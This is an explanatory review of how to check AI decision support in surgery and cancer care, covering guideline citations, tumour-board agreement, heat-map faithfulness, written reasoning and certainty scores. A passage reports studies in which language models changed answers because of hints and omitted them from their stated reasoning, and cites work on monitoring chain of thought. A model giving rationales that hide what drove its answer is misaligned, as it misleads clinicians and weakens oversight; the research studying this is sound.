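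Checking whether newer guidance has replaced a guideline's advice is better than applying a fixed age limit. Mastari illustrates his proposed system with a five-year limit for guidelines, though he doesn't offer it as a general rule. By late 2026 that limit would exclude the whole 2020 gallbladder guideline, including its advice on what to do when the critical view can't be obtained, even though a guideline on imaging doesn't replace that advice.

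A model can apply a guideline's advice to patients it doesn't cover, for example when recommending the timing of surgery for acute cholecystitis. Brunt and colleagues suggest operating within 72 hours of the first symptoms in mild cases, but they found too little evidence to make a recommendation for moderate or severe ones. In one study they relied on, compared with patients without acute inflammation, the odds of a duct injury were about the same in mild cases and 2.4 times as high in moderate cases. A model that applies the 72-hour advice to a moderate case can still link to a real passage and report it accurately. If its rationale includes the word "mild", the clinician can catch the error from the record. Brunt and colleagues also point out that the guideline doesn't support concluding that patients with moderate disease should wait.

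### When the critical view cannot be achieved

Suppose a surgeon is removing a badly inflamed gallbladder and cannot obtain the critical view of safety because scar tissue fills the hepatocystic triangle. An AI assistant, citing Brunt and colleagues, recommends removing the whole gallbladder "fundus first", starting at the far end and working down towards the ducts.

The passage exists, but it favours a different operation. If the surgeon can't achieve the critical view and can't define the ducts by other means such as imaging, Brunt and colleagues suggest considering subtotal removal rather than total fundus-first removal. In a subtotal removal, the surgeon takes out most of the gallbladder but leaves the part nearest the ducts, which avoids dissecting in the triangle.

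This recommendation has two conditions, and the one about imaging is easy to leave out of a summary. If the surgeon has not yet tried an X-ray or ultrasound, the recommendation does not yet apply, and the strong recommendation to image unclear anatomy comes first. An assistant that recommended subtotal removal before imaging would be naming the right operation too early.

Whether the assistant's advice conflicts with the guideline also depends on what the assistant means by "fundus first". The panel agreed unanimously that a surgeon can start at the far end of the gallbladder and still leave the last part behind. The panel thought the danger came from dissecting in the triangle. The advice therefore conflicts with the guideline where it calls for removing the whole organ. This matters because, in one series of eight devastating injuries to ducts and blood vessels, all eight happened during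 fundus-first dissection of severely inflamed gallbladders, after the surgeon had switched to open surgery.

The suggestion rests on expert opinion, because no study has compared the two operations directly. In the case series that Brunt and colleagues tabulated, keyhole subtotal removal led to one duct injury in 657 patients, but bile leaked in 161 of 580 (28%). In a Dutch study, 34% of patients needed a further procedure after subtotal removal, compared with 18% after total removal by open surgery. Each group had one duct injury, too few to show which operation protects the duct better. A surgeon who follows the suggestion accepts a higher risk of a leak, which is usually treatable, in the hope of avoiding an injury that may never fully heal.

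Other guidance is less definite. *Laparoscopic subtotal cholecystectomy for difficult gallbladder management* lists three options for a difficult gallbladder under the Tokyo Guidelines, an international set of recommendations on gallbladder inflammation: subtotal removal, fundus-first dissection and a switch to open surgery. The *2020 World Society of Emergency Surgery updated guidelines* (2020) treat subtotal removal as an option but describe the evidence as limited. The assistant's answer might therefore agree with the Tokyo Guidelines and disagree with the guideline it cites, so a claim that an answer is "consistent with guidelines" means little unless the assistant names the guideline.

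Reviewers also disagree about the evidence for subtotal gallbladder removal. *Evidence-based surgery for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* finds no evidence favouring it over the other techniques, while *Navigating the Impossible Gallbladder* finds strong support for it over total removal in difficult anatomy. Fong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *A 10-Year Real World Assessment of Longitudinal Outcomes Following Bailout Procedures*, still call the best choice controversial. Much of the dispute seems to be about how far to trust comparisons in which surgeons chose the operation to suit the patient. Brunt and colleagues considered such comparisons too flawed to use.

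### When a rectal cancer has disappeared

Agreement with a guideline helps less when the guideline permits opposite courses. Many patients with rectal cancer have chemotherapy and radiotherapy before surgery, and in some of them doctors can then no longer feel the tumour, see it through an endoscope or find it on an MRI scan. The surgeon can still remove the rectum in case cancer cells remain in its wall, but this is irreversible and can leave the patient with a permanent stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which stool passes into a bag. The alternative is surveillance, often called "watch and wait", in which doctors examine the patient frequently and operate only if the tumour grows back.

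Current guidelines may allow both removal and surveillance, usually on conditions such as an experienced team and a patient who will attend every examination. Suppose a hospital follows such a guideline, and one model recommends removal while another recommends surveillance. Each links to a real and current passage, reports it correctly and describes the patient accurately. Both recommendations pass all five questions, so agreement with the guideline cannot rule out either.

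The decision then depends on matters outside the guideline's text. The doctors have to judge how sure they are that the tumour has gone. The patient has to weigh life with a stoma against the chance that the cancer returns, and no model can infer that preference from a scan. Reversibility also matters, because removing the rectum is permanent. A patient under surveillance can usually still have the operation later, though a tumour that grows back may have spread by then.

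A useful rationale would name both surveillance and removal of the rectum, and give the fact about the patient that decided between them. A rationale that cites the passage permitting removal but omits surveillance could be accurate and still lead a patient to have the rectum removed without knowing there was an alternative.

The cited passage may also not apply to the patient. A "complete clinical response" means that doctors find no tumour on examination. A "complete pathological response" means that a pathologist finds no living cancer cells in the tissue the surgeon has removed, so it can't be established while the rectum is still in place. The two terms look alike in a summary. If a model's output uses survival figures for complete pathological responses to support surveillance, those figures come from patients who have already had the operation.

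### How often language models agree

Researchers compare language models' answers either with guidelines or with the decisions of tumour boards, the meetings at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists settle a patient's treatment. Krollmann and colleagues used both for 30 patients who had undergone surgery for cancer of the pancreas, stomach or bowel. They gave GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model, the guideline documents but no internet access, and asked it what treatment should follow. The model answered each case three times on different days, and the researchers took the majority answer.

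The model and the hospital's tumour board each agreed fully with the German guidelines in 21 of the 30 cases (70%). With so few patients, the model's true rate could plausibly lie between about 50% and 85%. Both agreed with the guidelines in 17 cases. There was full agreement in all 10 stage I cases but in only 5 of the 10 stage II cases, where the guidelines often leave chemotherapy to the doctor's discretion.

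Of the 90 separate answers, 23 departed from the guidelines. Nine got the main treatment right but a detail wrong, such as the type or length of chemotherapy. The other 14 got the main treatment wrong or left it out. Six of these recommended too much treatment, six too little, and two gave no definite answer. The model's answers also varied between runs, which a clinician who asks only once would not see. The researchers put each case to it under German, European and American guidelines, and the three runs matched completely in only 61 of the 90 combinations of case and guideline.

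The patients in that study had already had their operations, so it provides little evidence about decisions to operate. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) included some such decisions. It compared two Google models with a Turkish hospital's tumour board in 300 cases of bowel cancer. Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model, received the full text of a US guideline with every case. MedGemma 27B, a smaller model that Google trained on medical material, received only the case. The table shows the number of cases in which each model chose the same kind of treatment as the board. MedGemma's results are from its least random setting.

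| Board's decision | Cases | Gemini 2.5 | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery or another procedure | 9 | 3 (33%) | 1 (11%) |
| Chemotherapy before or after surgery | 126 | 108 (86%) | 117 (93%) |
| Palliative chemotherapy | 28 | 26 (93%) | 20 (71%) |
| Chemoradiotherapy | 33 | 25 (76%) | 23 (70%) |
| Surveillance | 84 | 75 (89%) | 33 (39%) |
| Further tests | 20 | 18 (90%) | 17 (85%) |
| All | 300 | 255 (85%) | 211 (70%) |

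Gemini's overall score of 85% depends very little on the nine surgical decisions. It would have been 84% if Gemini had missed all nine and 87% if it had matched them all. Gemini missed six, and in those it recommended palliative chemotherapy, which aims to control a cancer without curing it. Nine cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they are the ones closest to an irreversible step.

The same problem affects *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a study of cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. The models' recommendations matched the board's in roughly 60% to 70% of cases, but 77 of the board's 107 decisions were for chemotherapy.

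Measured agreement also depends on how finely researchers define a match. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* tested two small models on 17 patients during a hospital's regular tumor board meetings. One of them, gemma-3-12b, matched the board on whether to aim for a cure in 16 cases (94%) but put the same treatment first in only six (35%). Results also depend heavily on the model. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, one model's recommendations agreed substantially with the board's, while those of a more cautious model agreed much less often.

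### Does giving the model the guideline help?

In Farzaliyeva and colleagues' results, Gemini matched the board in 44 more cases than MedGemma did, and 42 of those were surveillance cases. MedGemma recommended chemotherapy before or after surgery for 49 of the 84 patients whom the board chose only to watch. A guideline that specifies when no further treatment is necessary could plausibly reduce such recommendations.

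But the two models differ in size and training as well as in what text they received, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the text, as Farzaliyeva and colleagues acknowledge. Their computers could not run MedGemma with the whole guideline. A fair test would give the same model the same cases with and without the guideline. Krollmann and colleagues' model had the guidelines and still departed from them in nine of 30 cases, so access alone does not ensure agreement.

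Mastari reaches a similar view of source-linked answers. Many systems now use retrieval, which means they search a collection of documents and give the model relevant extracts before it answers. He cites a preprint on breast cancer decisions in which retrieval alone did not reduce unjustified inferences compared with an unaided model, but adding a rule that blocked claims without sufficient evidence did. One would expect this if retrieval mainly ensures that the cited passage exists, and most of the remaining errors come from applying it to the patient.

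Mastari proposes tying every claim to a section, version and date, and making the system decline to answer when no authorised source supports the claim. The system would also record what it retrieved, so an investigator could reconstruct the answer later. If a guideline doesn't cover a patient's unusual anatomy, the system could summarise other research and mark the gap. Mastari heads a company that works on such systems, and he presents no test of the design. Even if it works as intended, it would mostly resolve the questions about the source, and the clinician would still have to decide whether the guideline applies to the patient.

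Krollmann et al. and Farzaliyeva et al. scored the treatments that the models recommended, not the references the models gave, so their agreement rates don't measure how often a model invents a guideline passage or relies on an outdated one.

### Scoring the reasons

Few researchers have scored an AI's reasons separately from its conclusions. This is difficult because experts can disagree about the reasons, as they did in an early pilot study by Nir Horesh and colleagues. Farzaliyeva and colleagues report that experts in the study compared ChatGPT's advice with a tumour board's decisions for 15 patients with bowel or anal cancer. The researchers measured agreement among the experts using kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa ranged from 0.33 to 0.58 on whether the advice matched the board's decisions, but only from 0.05 to 0.09 on the justification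 for the advice.

When experts agree so little on whether a justification is good, their judgment can't be used as the standard. The five questions might work better because they replace one broad judgment with narrower ones, most of which have a definite answer. Two surgeons may disagree on whether a rationale is "well justified" and still agree that the cited passage covers only mild cholecystitis. Nobody seems to have tested whether surgeons agree more on the narrower questions.

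In *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks* (2022), Hwang, Lee and colleagues explained a sleep-staging model's outputs using the brain-wave patterns that technicians are meant to look for under the professional scoring manual. The technicians had asked for this so they could see whether the model had found the right patterns and used them. Among those with less than five years' experience, accuracy rose from 56.8 to 60.6 on a 100-point scale. The gain was modest and only nine technicians took part, but the explanations gave them something definite to compare with the manual.

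### When a departure from the guideline is right

A researcher who counts every departure from a guideline as an error will include justified ones. The tumour board in Krollmann and colleagues' study departed from the German guidelines in nine of 30 cases, and we shouldn't assume that the specialists were wrong each time. Specialists may depart from a guideline because a patient is too frail for chemotherapy or has refused it. A model that is given only a written summary can miss such facts and follow the guideline when it shouldn't.

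Using the board's decisions as the standard has the opposite weakness, because a hospital's habits then count as correct. In Farzaliyeva and colleagues' study, the two specialists who rated the safety of each recommendation sat on the board whose decisions were the standard. They judged seven of Gemini's 300 recommendations harmful and 37 of MedGemma's. They didn't know which model had written each recommendation, but they may still have tended to see departures from their own board's practice as risks. In one case in the head and neck study, the board changed its mind after a model flagged that a follow-up examination had not yet taken place.

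Guidelines also fall behind the evidence. In July 2026 the American College of Surgeons summarised a study by Mullens and colleagues of older US patients who had gallbladder surgery between 2011 and 2023. The study compared surgeons who never, sometimes or almost always X-rayed the bile ducts. The panel that wrote the newer SAGES guideline could not have considered this study. An output that departs from the guideline because of such a study might be more up to date than the guideline, or it might rely too heavily on one study. The clinician can judge which only if the rationale names the study.

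An AI's departure from a guideline is much easier to check when the output gives a reason. If the guideline recommends chemotherapy, an output that says only "No chemotherapy" looks like an error. "The guideline recommends chemotherapy, but this patient's kidneys are too weak for the drug" makes two claims that a clinician can verify in a few minutes, one against the guideline and the other against a blood test.

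## Whether an explanation shows what the model did

A blood test can confirm that a patient's kidneys are too weak for a chemotherapy drug, but not that the model advised against chemotherapy for that reason. The model might have relied on the patient's age and mentioned the kidneys only because doctors often mention them in similar records. A heat map can likewise mislead a surgeon about what a model based its verdict on.

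### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it looks right to an expert, and faithful if it describes what produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg warn against confusing the two, because an explanation can be either one without the other.

Suppose developers train a model on images from past operations to judge whether the surgeon has achieved the critical view of safety. In most of the images labelled "achieved", the surgeon has already brought in the clip applier, the instrument that places clips on the duct. The model learns to output "achieved" whenever a clip applier is visible. Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training images but isn't the reason for it.

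A heat map that coloured the clip applier would faithfully show what the model used, but surgeons would find it implausible because an instrument is no evidence of what lies under the fat. A map that coloured the hepatocystic triangle would seem plausible, since a surgeon would examine that area, but it would be unfaithful because the model did not use it.

A surgeon who compares the second map with the anatomy tests the explanation, not the model. The check succeeds because the coloured area is the triangle. But if another surgeon brings in the clip applier early, the model will report "achieved" with fat still in the triangle, and the map may look just as reassuring. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) describes a convincing but unfaithful map as more worrying than the reverse, because nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking.

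*Mitigating Biases in Surgical Operating Rooms with Geometry* (2025) reports a real shortcut of this kind. The researchers made heat maps for models that learned to recognise individual staff members in recordings of simulated operations. The maps highlighted distinctive eyewear and street shoes under the surgical gowns. They were useful because they were implausible, since nobody would want a system to identify a surgeon by shoes.

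An explanation's faithfulness to what the model did matters most when the surgeon accepts the model's conclusion because the explanation looks sound, and less when the surgeon can check the output directly, such as an overlay's label on a tube.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM is one of the most common methods for making heat maps in medicine. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) designed it for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of small learned filters. The last of these layers produces a set of coarse grids called channels, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM uses this layer because its patterns are the most meaningful and still have a position in the image.

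The method has four steps.

1. Calculate the gradient of the verdict's score for every cell of every channel. The gradient is the amount by which the score would change, per unit, if the value in that cell rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients within each channel. The average is the channel's weight.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight and add the channels together, cell by cell.
4. Keep the positive results, set the negative ones to zero, and stretch the grid over the image.

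In symbols, let y be the score, A_k(i, j) the value of channel k in cell (i, j), and Z the number of cells:

weight of channel k: α_k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j), summed over all cells

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ α_k × A_k(i, j)), summed over all channels

The table shows an invented example with four cells and two channels. For simplicity, the model's score is the sum of each value times its gradient.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
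|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, values | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | |
| Channel 1, gradients | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Channel 2, values | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | |
| Channel 2, gradients | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Weighted sum | 4 | 3 | −3 | −1 | |
| Grad-CAM map | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | |
| Actual contribution to the score | 8 | −1 | −3 | −1 | |

The weights are 1 and −1, so the top right cell gets 1 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 3, and Grad-CAM colours it three-quarters as strongly as the top left cell. But the top right cell lowered the score by 1. Channel 1 has a high value there, which had no effect on the score because the gradient in that cell is zero. Grad-CAM still counts it because it averages each channel's gradients over all the cells.

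*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) identified this flaw and proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each value by its own gradient instead of the average. In the example, HiResCAM would colour only the top left cell. The paper proves that HiResCAM highlights only places that raised the score if the network ends in a single layer of the simple kind in the example. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map for networks that average each channel before that final layer.

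### What a heat map leaves out

Grad-CAM discards the evidence against a verdict. The bottom left cell lowered the score by 3, but it is left blank, just like a cell with no effect. In a gallbladder operation, that cell could show the patch of fat that almost changed the verdict from "achieved" to "not achieved". The grid is also coarse. In some older networks it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers about 7% of the picture's width and can be wider than a duct.

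Even a perfectly faithful heat map shows only which part of the image influenced the model's output. A surgeon can't tell from a bright patch over a tube whether the model relied on the tube's width, its colour or the glare of the lamp on it, or whether the model interpreted the tube correctly. A model that mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct may still highlight the right part of the screen. Surgeons surveyed for *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* rated heat maps the least effective display overall.

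### Removing the highlighted region

The most direct test of a heat map is to remove what it highlights and see whether the output changes. The tester records the model's score on the whole image, then covers regions one by one, starting with the most strongly highlighted, and reruns the model after each. The tester then repeats the procedure in random order. If the map is faithful, the score should fall faster when regions are covered in the map's order. The reverse version starts with an empty image and restores the highlighted regions first.

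In the clip applier example, covering the triangle would leave the verdict at "achieved", which would expose the plausible map as unfaithful.

Covering a region with a black square may lower the score because of the square itself, since the training images included none. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters on breast MRI scans. They used a transformer, a newer kind of network that divides an image into patches, and compared seven ways of making heat maps. The table gives the model's average confidence as the researchers removed more of the image. Lower numbers are better.

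| How they removed a region | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted it black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Painted it white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Used the darkest shade in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Made the model ignore it | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM did barely better than random order when the researchers covered regions with black squares, but much better when they made the model ignore those regions, which they consider the soundest method. A manufacturer could therefore make the same heat map look useless or good by choosing how to run the test. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in every row despite its mathematical guarantee, which doesn't cover this kind of network. The model classified only 57% of the scans correctly, so the ranking may differ for a more accurate model.

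A saliency map can pass the removal test and still miss the disease. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tested three networks on 1,345 mammogram images with cancer. In 94% to 99% of the images, removing the most highlighted areas lowered the score more than removing the least highlighted ones did. Yet the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the cancer, or within 5 mm of it, in only 58% of images of less dense breasts and 44% of images of dense ones. About half of this 14-point gap disappeared after Jaheen adjusted for differences such as the type of cancer, and the rest could be due to chance.

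Some of the misses probably come from the models rather than the maps. Jaheen also replaced the cancer in the images with surrounding tissue and measured how far the score fell, compared with replacing other areas of the same shape. When breasts were dense, the models relied less on the cancer. A radiologist who saw a bright patch beside a tumour might dismiss the map as inaccurate even though it correctly showed that the model had relied on something else.

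### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a model has learned. They made a map from a trained model, then replaced its learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, making a new map each time until every layer was random. In a second test, they trained a model on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels, and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

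Maps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed even after what the model had learned was erased. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without learning. Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation's failure is easy to miss in surgery because surgeons hope to see the edges of ducts and vessels highlighted.

Passing the test proves little on its own. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. In the numerical example, Grad-CAM would pass because new weights would change its map, but the map would still colour a cell that counted against the verdict. Failing isn't conclusive either. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed once the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label.

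*Surgical Gesture Recognition Based on Bidirectional Multi-Layer Independently RNN* (2021) compares a model's Grad-CAM maps before and after the researchers adapted it to surgical images. The maps highlighted seemingly random areas at first, but after the adaptation they highlighted the suture, the needle and the tips of the instruments. The maps evidently depended on training, and they became plausible. However, only removing the needle from the images and retesting the model could show that it needed the needle to recognise the gesture.

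### Changing one clinical fact

Testers check a written rationale by changing a fact in the input, because the rationale doesn't mark a region of an image that they could cover. Suppose a model recommends removing an inflamed gallbladder this week, citing mild inflammation as the reason. The tester changes "mild" to "moderate" in the record, leaves everything else alone, and runs the model again.

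| Recommendation | Rationale | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes to match | The fact influenced both |
| Changes | Doesn't mention the fact | The rationale leaves out a reason that mattered |
| Stays the same | Changes to match | The stated reason may not have mattered |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model probably ignored the fact |

The third result does not always indicate a problem, since a second reason may be enough to support the recommendation. Testers therefore need to use many cases and make several changes to each.

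Changing a fact in an image is harder, because the edited image has to look real. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes chest X-rays as the only kind of medical image with both the public editing tools and the expert markings that such a test needs. Its tests also cover only cases that the model answered correctly, although the explanations that accompany wrong answers matter more to a surgeon.

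During an operation, however, a surgeon can change the scene directly, for example by taking the clip applier out of view for a few seconds. If the "achieved" verdict then disappears, it depended on the instrument. If the verdict stays, the surgeon has ruled out that shortcut, but the model may still be using others.

### Shortcuts and early tests on chest X-rays

Shortcuts first attracted wide attention in chest X-ray models. Some models for detecting a collapsed lung relied on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. They scored well on patients who already had a drain, but a patient with an undiagnosed collapsed lung doesn't have one. DeGrave and colleagues found in 2021 that models for detecting COVID-19 had also learned shortcuts. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* lists portable X-ray machines and hospital-specific features among the cues that such models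 used. Sicker patients are more likely to have a portable X-ray, so a model can partly infer the diagnosis from the type of machine.

A clinician could have spotted such a model with a faithful heat map, but the maps of the time performed poorly. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* summarises the work of Arun and colleagues (2021), who tested eight kinds of heat map on X-rays of pneumonia and collapsed lungs and concluded that the use of these maps in medical imaging needs more scrutiny. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven kinds with radiologists' markings. Grad-CAM came closest, but all seven fell short of the human standard. Such comparisons mainly test plausibility, so a poor score could mean that the map was bad or that the model relied on the wrong part of the image.

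Of 179 radiology studies between 2016 and early 2021 that included explanations, only one formally measured the quality of those explanations, according to a survey cited in the same 2026 review.

### Tests of newer medical image models

Many newer systems are vision-language models. Their heat maps often show attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the calculation. These weights don't necessarily show what the model used to reach its output, though they are easy to read that way.

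Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested that interpretation in *Attention Without Grounding*. They divided each chest X-ray into 256 squares, covered one square at a time with grey, and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. They then measured the correlation between the resulting map of regions that affected the answer and the attention map. A correlation of 1 would mean that the squares ranked in the same order on both maps, and 0 would mean that the maps were unrelated.

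For three versions of Google's MedGemma 4B, the correlation was between −0.17 and −0.05. For Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model tested on a coarser grid, it was −0.12. On a second set of X-rays, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, at about 0.06. These results suggest that attention had almost nothing to do with which regions mattered. The original MedGemma model also placed less of its attention inside the radiologists' boxes (3.7%) than inside boxes the researchers placed elsewhere (4.2% to 5.2%).

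One model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14 between its attention map and the image regions that affected its answer. Its map matched slightly better only because hardly any region affected the answer, which stayed the same without the image 99.1% of the time.

The test itself doesn't seem to have caused the failure, since two conventional networks trained only on chest X-rays produced Grad-CAM maps that matched radiologists' outlines clearly better than shuffled maps did. But the brightest point of one network's maps fell inside the outline in only 37.5% of cases. The vision-language models in the study were small, with three to eight billion parameters, and nobody has shown whether larger ones do better. Until someone tests a particular surgical system this way, its attention map is weak evidence of what the model used.

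Researchers who rely on attention to study errors face the same problem. In *PSF-Med* (2026), models sometimes changed their answer when the researchers reworded the question, and in those cases their attention to the correct region was 41% lower. This suggests the models were making less use of the relevant finding, but the researchers warn that attention is an imperfect measure of that.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

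A language model learns to write text that resembles good explanations, but nothing in that process ensures that the text describes the calculation behind the answer. Its rationale still looks more transparent than a heat map because it gives reasons. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favours plausibility. For example, the developers of ReasonCVS trained its last step on rationales that another model wrote after being given the correct verdict.

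Researchers can expose reasons that a model leaves out of its explanation by adding a hint to the question. They ask the question once without the hint, then again with an irrelevant hint that points to a different answer, such as a note that a senior colleague favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in their prompts so that the right option was always "(A)". The models they tested then chose "(A)" more often on new questions and justified it without mentioning the pattern.

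Later models that write out long reasoning before they answer did better, but not by enough. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured how often a model reported using a hint that had changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, so current rates may differ.

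*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that leaving out a hint makes a rationale incomplete but not necessarily false, because no short text can report everything that influenced an answer. This is a fair point about the word "faithful", but an incomplete rationale can still mislead a surgeon. If a model recommended an operation mainly because the referring doctor's letter favoured one, and its rationale accurately described the inflammation but left out the letter, the recommendation would look like an independent second opinion when it mostly repeated the referring doctor's.

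Tests of medical models have found similar results. *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (2025) added cues to questions about chest X-rays. Models that acknowledged a cue did not necessarily base their reasoning on the image. Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did.

A simpler test is to remove the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) counts a model as relying on the image only if its answer changes when the image is missing or uninformative. LLaVA-RAD nearly always gave the same answer without the X-ray. If a model does this, a rationale that begins "the X-ray shows an enlarged heart" can't be faithful. *S-Chain* (2025) reports that when researchers gave models the coordinates of the relevant region, the rationales often named suitable anatomical terms but made little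 use of the position.

Another method is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If a model still answers "achieved" after a tester changes "the triangle is clear" to "fat covers the triangle", that sentence probably did not affect the answer. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because models tend to defer to whatever text they receive. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) adds controls to separate this deference from real dependence on the reasoning.

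Asking a model to reason can also make its answer worse. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that models reasoning step by step were often less accurate on medical images than the same models answering directly. It attributes this to the models' poor perception of subtle findings.

Developers are cautious about relying on a model's written reasoning. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading it is a promising way to notice unwanted behaviour, but not sufficient to rule such behaviour out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations reached a similar view. They called this opportunity for monitoring fragile because future training methods could make the reasoning less informative. Both papers are about supervising AI systems in general. A surgeon has a harder task, because they have to judge a single case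 in little time and can't rerun the model many times.

### Models built from named concepts

One response to these problems is to build models that base their output on concepts clinicians already use, instead of explaining opaque models afterwards. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, there is a strong argument for preferring such a model when it performs as well as an opaque one. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) described the standard design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One part of the model turns the image into scores for named concepts, and a second part calculates the output from those scores alone. In their knee X-ray model, the concepts included bone spurs and the output was the severity of arthritis.

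A version for gallbladder surgery might score three concepts, one for each condition of the critical view. If the model wrongly scored the triangle as clear, a surgeon who noticed could correct that score, and the model would recalculate the verdict. The explanation seems faithful by design, because the model calculates the verdict only from the scores.

The weakness is that a score can carry information about something other than the concept it is named for. Suppose the second part averages the three scores and reports "achieved" if the average is above 0.88. Suppose also that, during training, the first part learns to score each concept 0.90 when a clip applier is visible and 0.86 when it isn't. A surgeon would read either score as "condition met", but the verdict would depend entirely on whether a clip applier is visible. Researchers call this leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021)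 demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* and found that the obvious remedies did not fully work.

Rounding each score to yes or no before the second part uses it would remove the leak in this example. It would also discard information about borderline cases, which can make the verdicts less accurate. Rounding can't help if the clip applier changes a concept score from 0.3 to 0.9, because the concept score itself then depends on the shortcut. ReasonCVS could leak in a similar way, since its last step gives more weight to answers with high certainty scores.

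A related method, TCAV, can test a finished model for a shortcut. The tester collects images with and without a clip applier, finds the direction in the model's internal calculations that separates the two groups, and measures how often a step in that direction raises the score for "achieved". If it nearly always does, the model has probably learned the shortcut. The method covers only the concepts the tester chooses to try, so the tester has to suspect the clip applier first.

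Concept models still have a practical advantage over models that give only a verdict. They make claims about the patient, such as "the triangle is clear", that a surgeon can check on the screen even if the model reached them by a shortcut. Each check applies only to that claim in that patient, so the surgeon has to repeat it for the next one.

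## Certainty scores and what they leave out

A certainty score such as "cystic duct: 92%" doesn't include the reason for the label. Two models could both show 92%, one because the tube ends in the gallbladder and the other because a clip applier is in view. The score therefore gives a surgeon nothing specific to check, whereas a surgeon who reads "the triangle is clear" can look at the triangle.

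A single operation can't show that a score was wrong, either. If the tube turns out to be the common bile duct, the score had allowed an 8% chance of that. Testing the scores means comparing many of them with what the structures really were, so the surgeon depends on tests other people have already done. A low score can still be a useful warning to look again, provided the score falls when the model is likely to be wrong.

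### Ambiguous scenes and unfamiliar scenes

In an ambiguous scene, the image doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer, for example because fat covers the place where a tube ends. Moving the fat would help, but more training images wouldn't. An unfamiliar scene may be clear but differ from the images the model learned from, perhaps because an earlier operation left scars. In that case, the model needs more training images of that kind.

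Many certainty scores reflect how ambiguous a scene is for the model but not how unfamiliar it is. A typical segmentation model gives every pixel a probability for each of its labels, and these probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose the only labels are "cystic duct", "cystic artery" and "background", and a stray hepatic duct comes into view. The model has to divide 100% among the three labels, and it may give 97% to "cystic duct" because that is what the tube most resembles. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* warns of the same problem in scores that surgeons have already used in live operations.

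Detecting unfamiliarity often requires running several versions of the model on the same image. Developers can train several models separately, or they can use Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a different random part of one network on each run. For example, two pixels might both average a 50% probability of "duct" over ten runs. At the first pixel, every run gives about 50%, which suggests ambiguity. At the second, five runs give 95% and five give 5%, which suggests that the training images weren't enough to determine the answer. The versions can also agree and be wrong, since they all learned from similar images.

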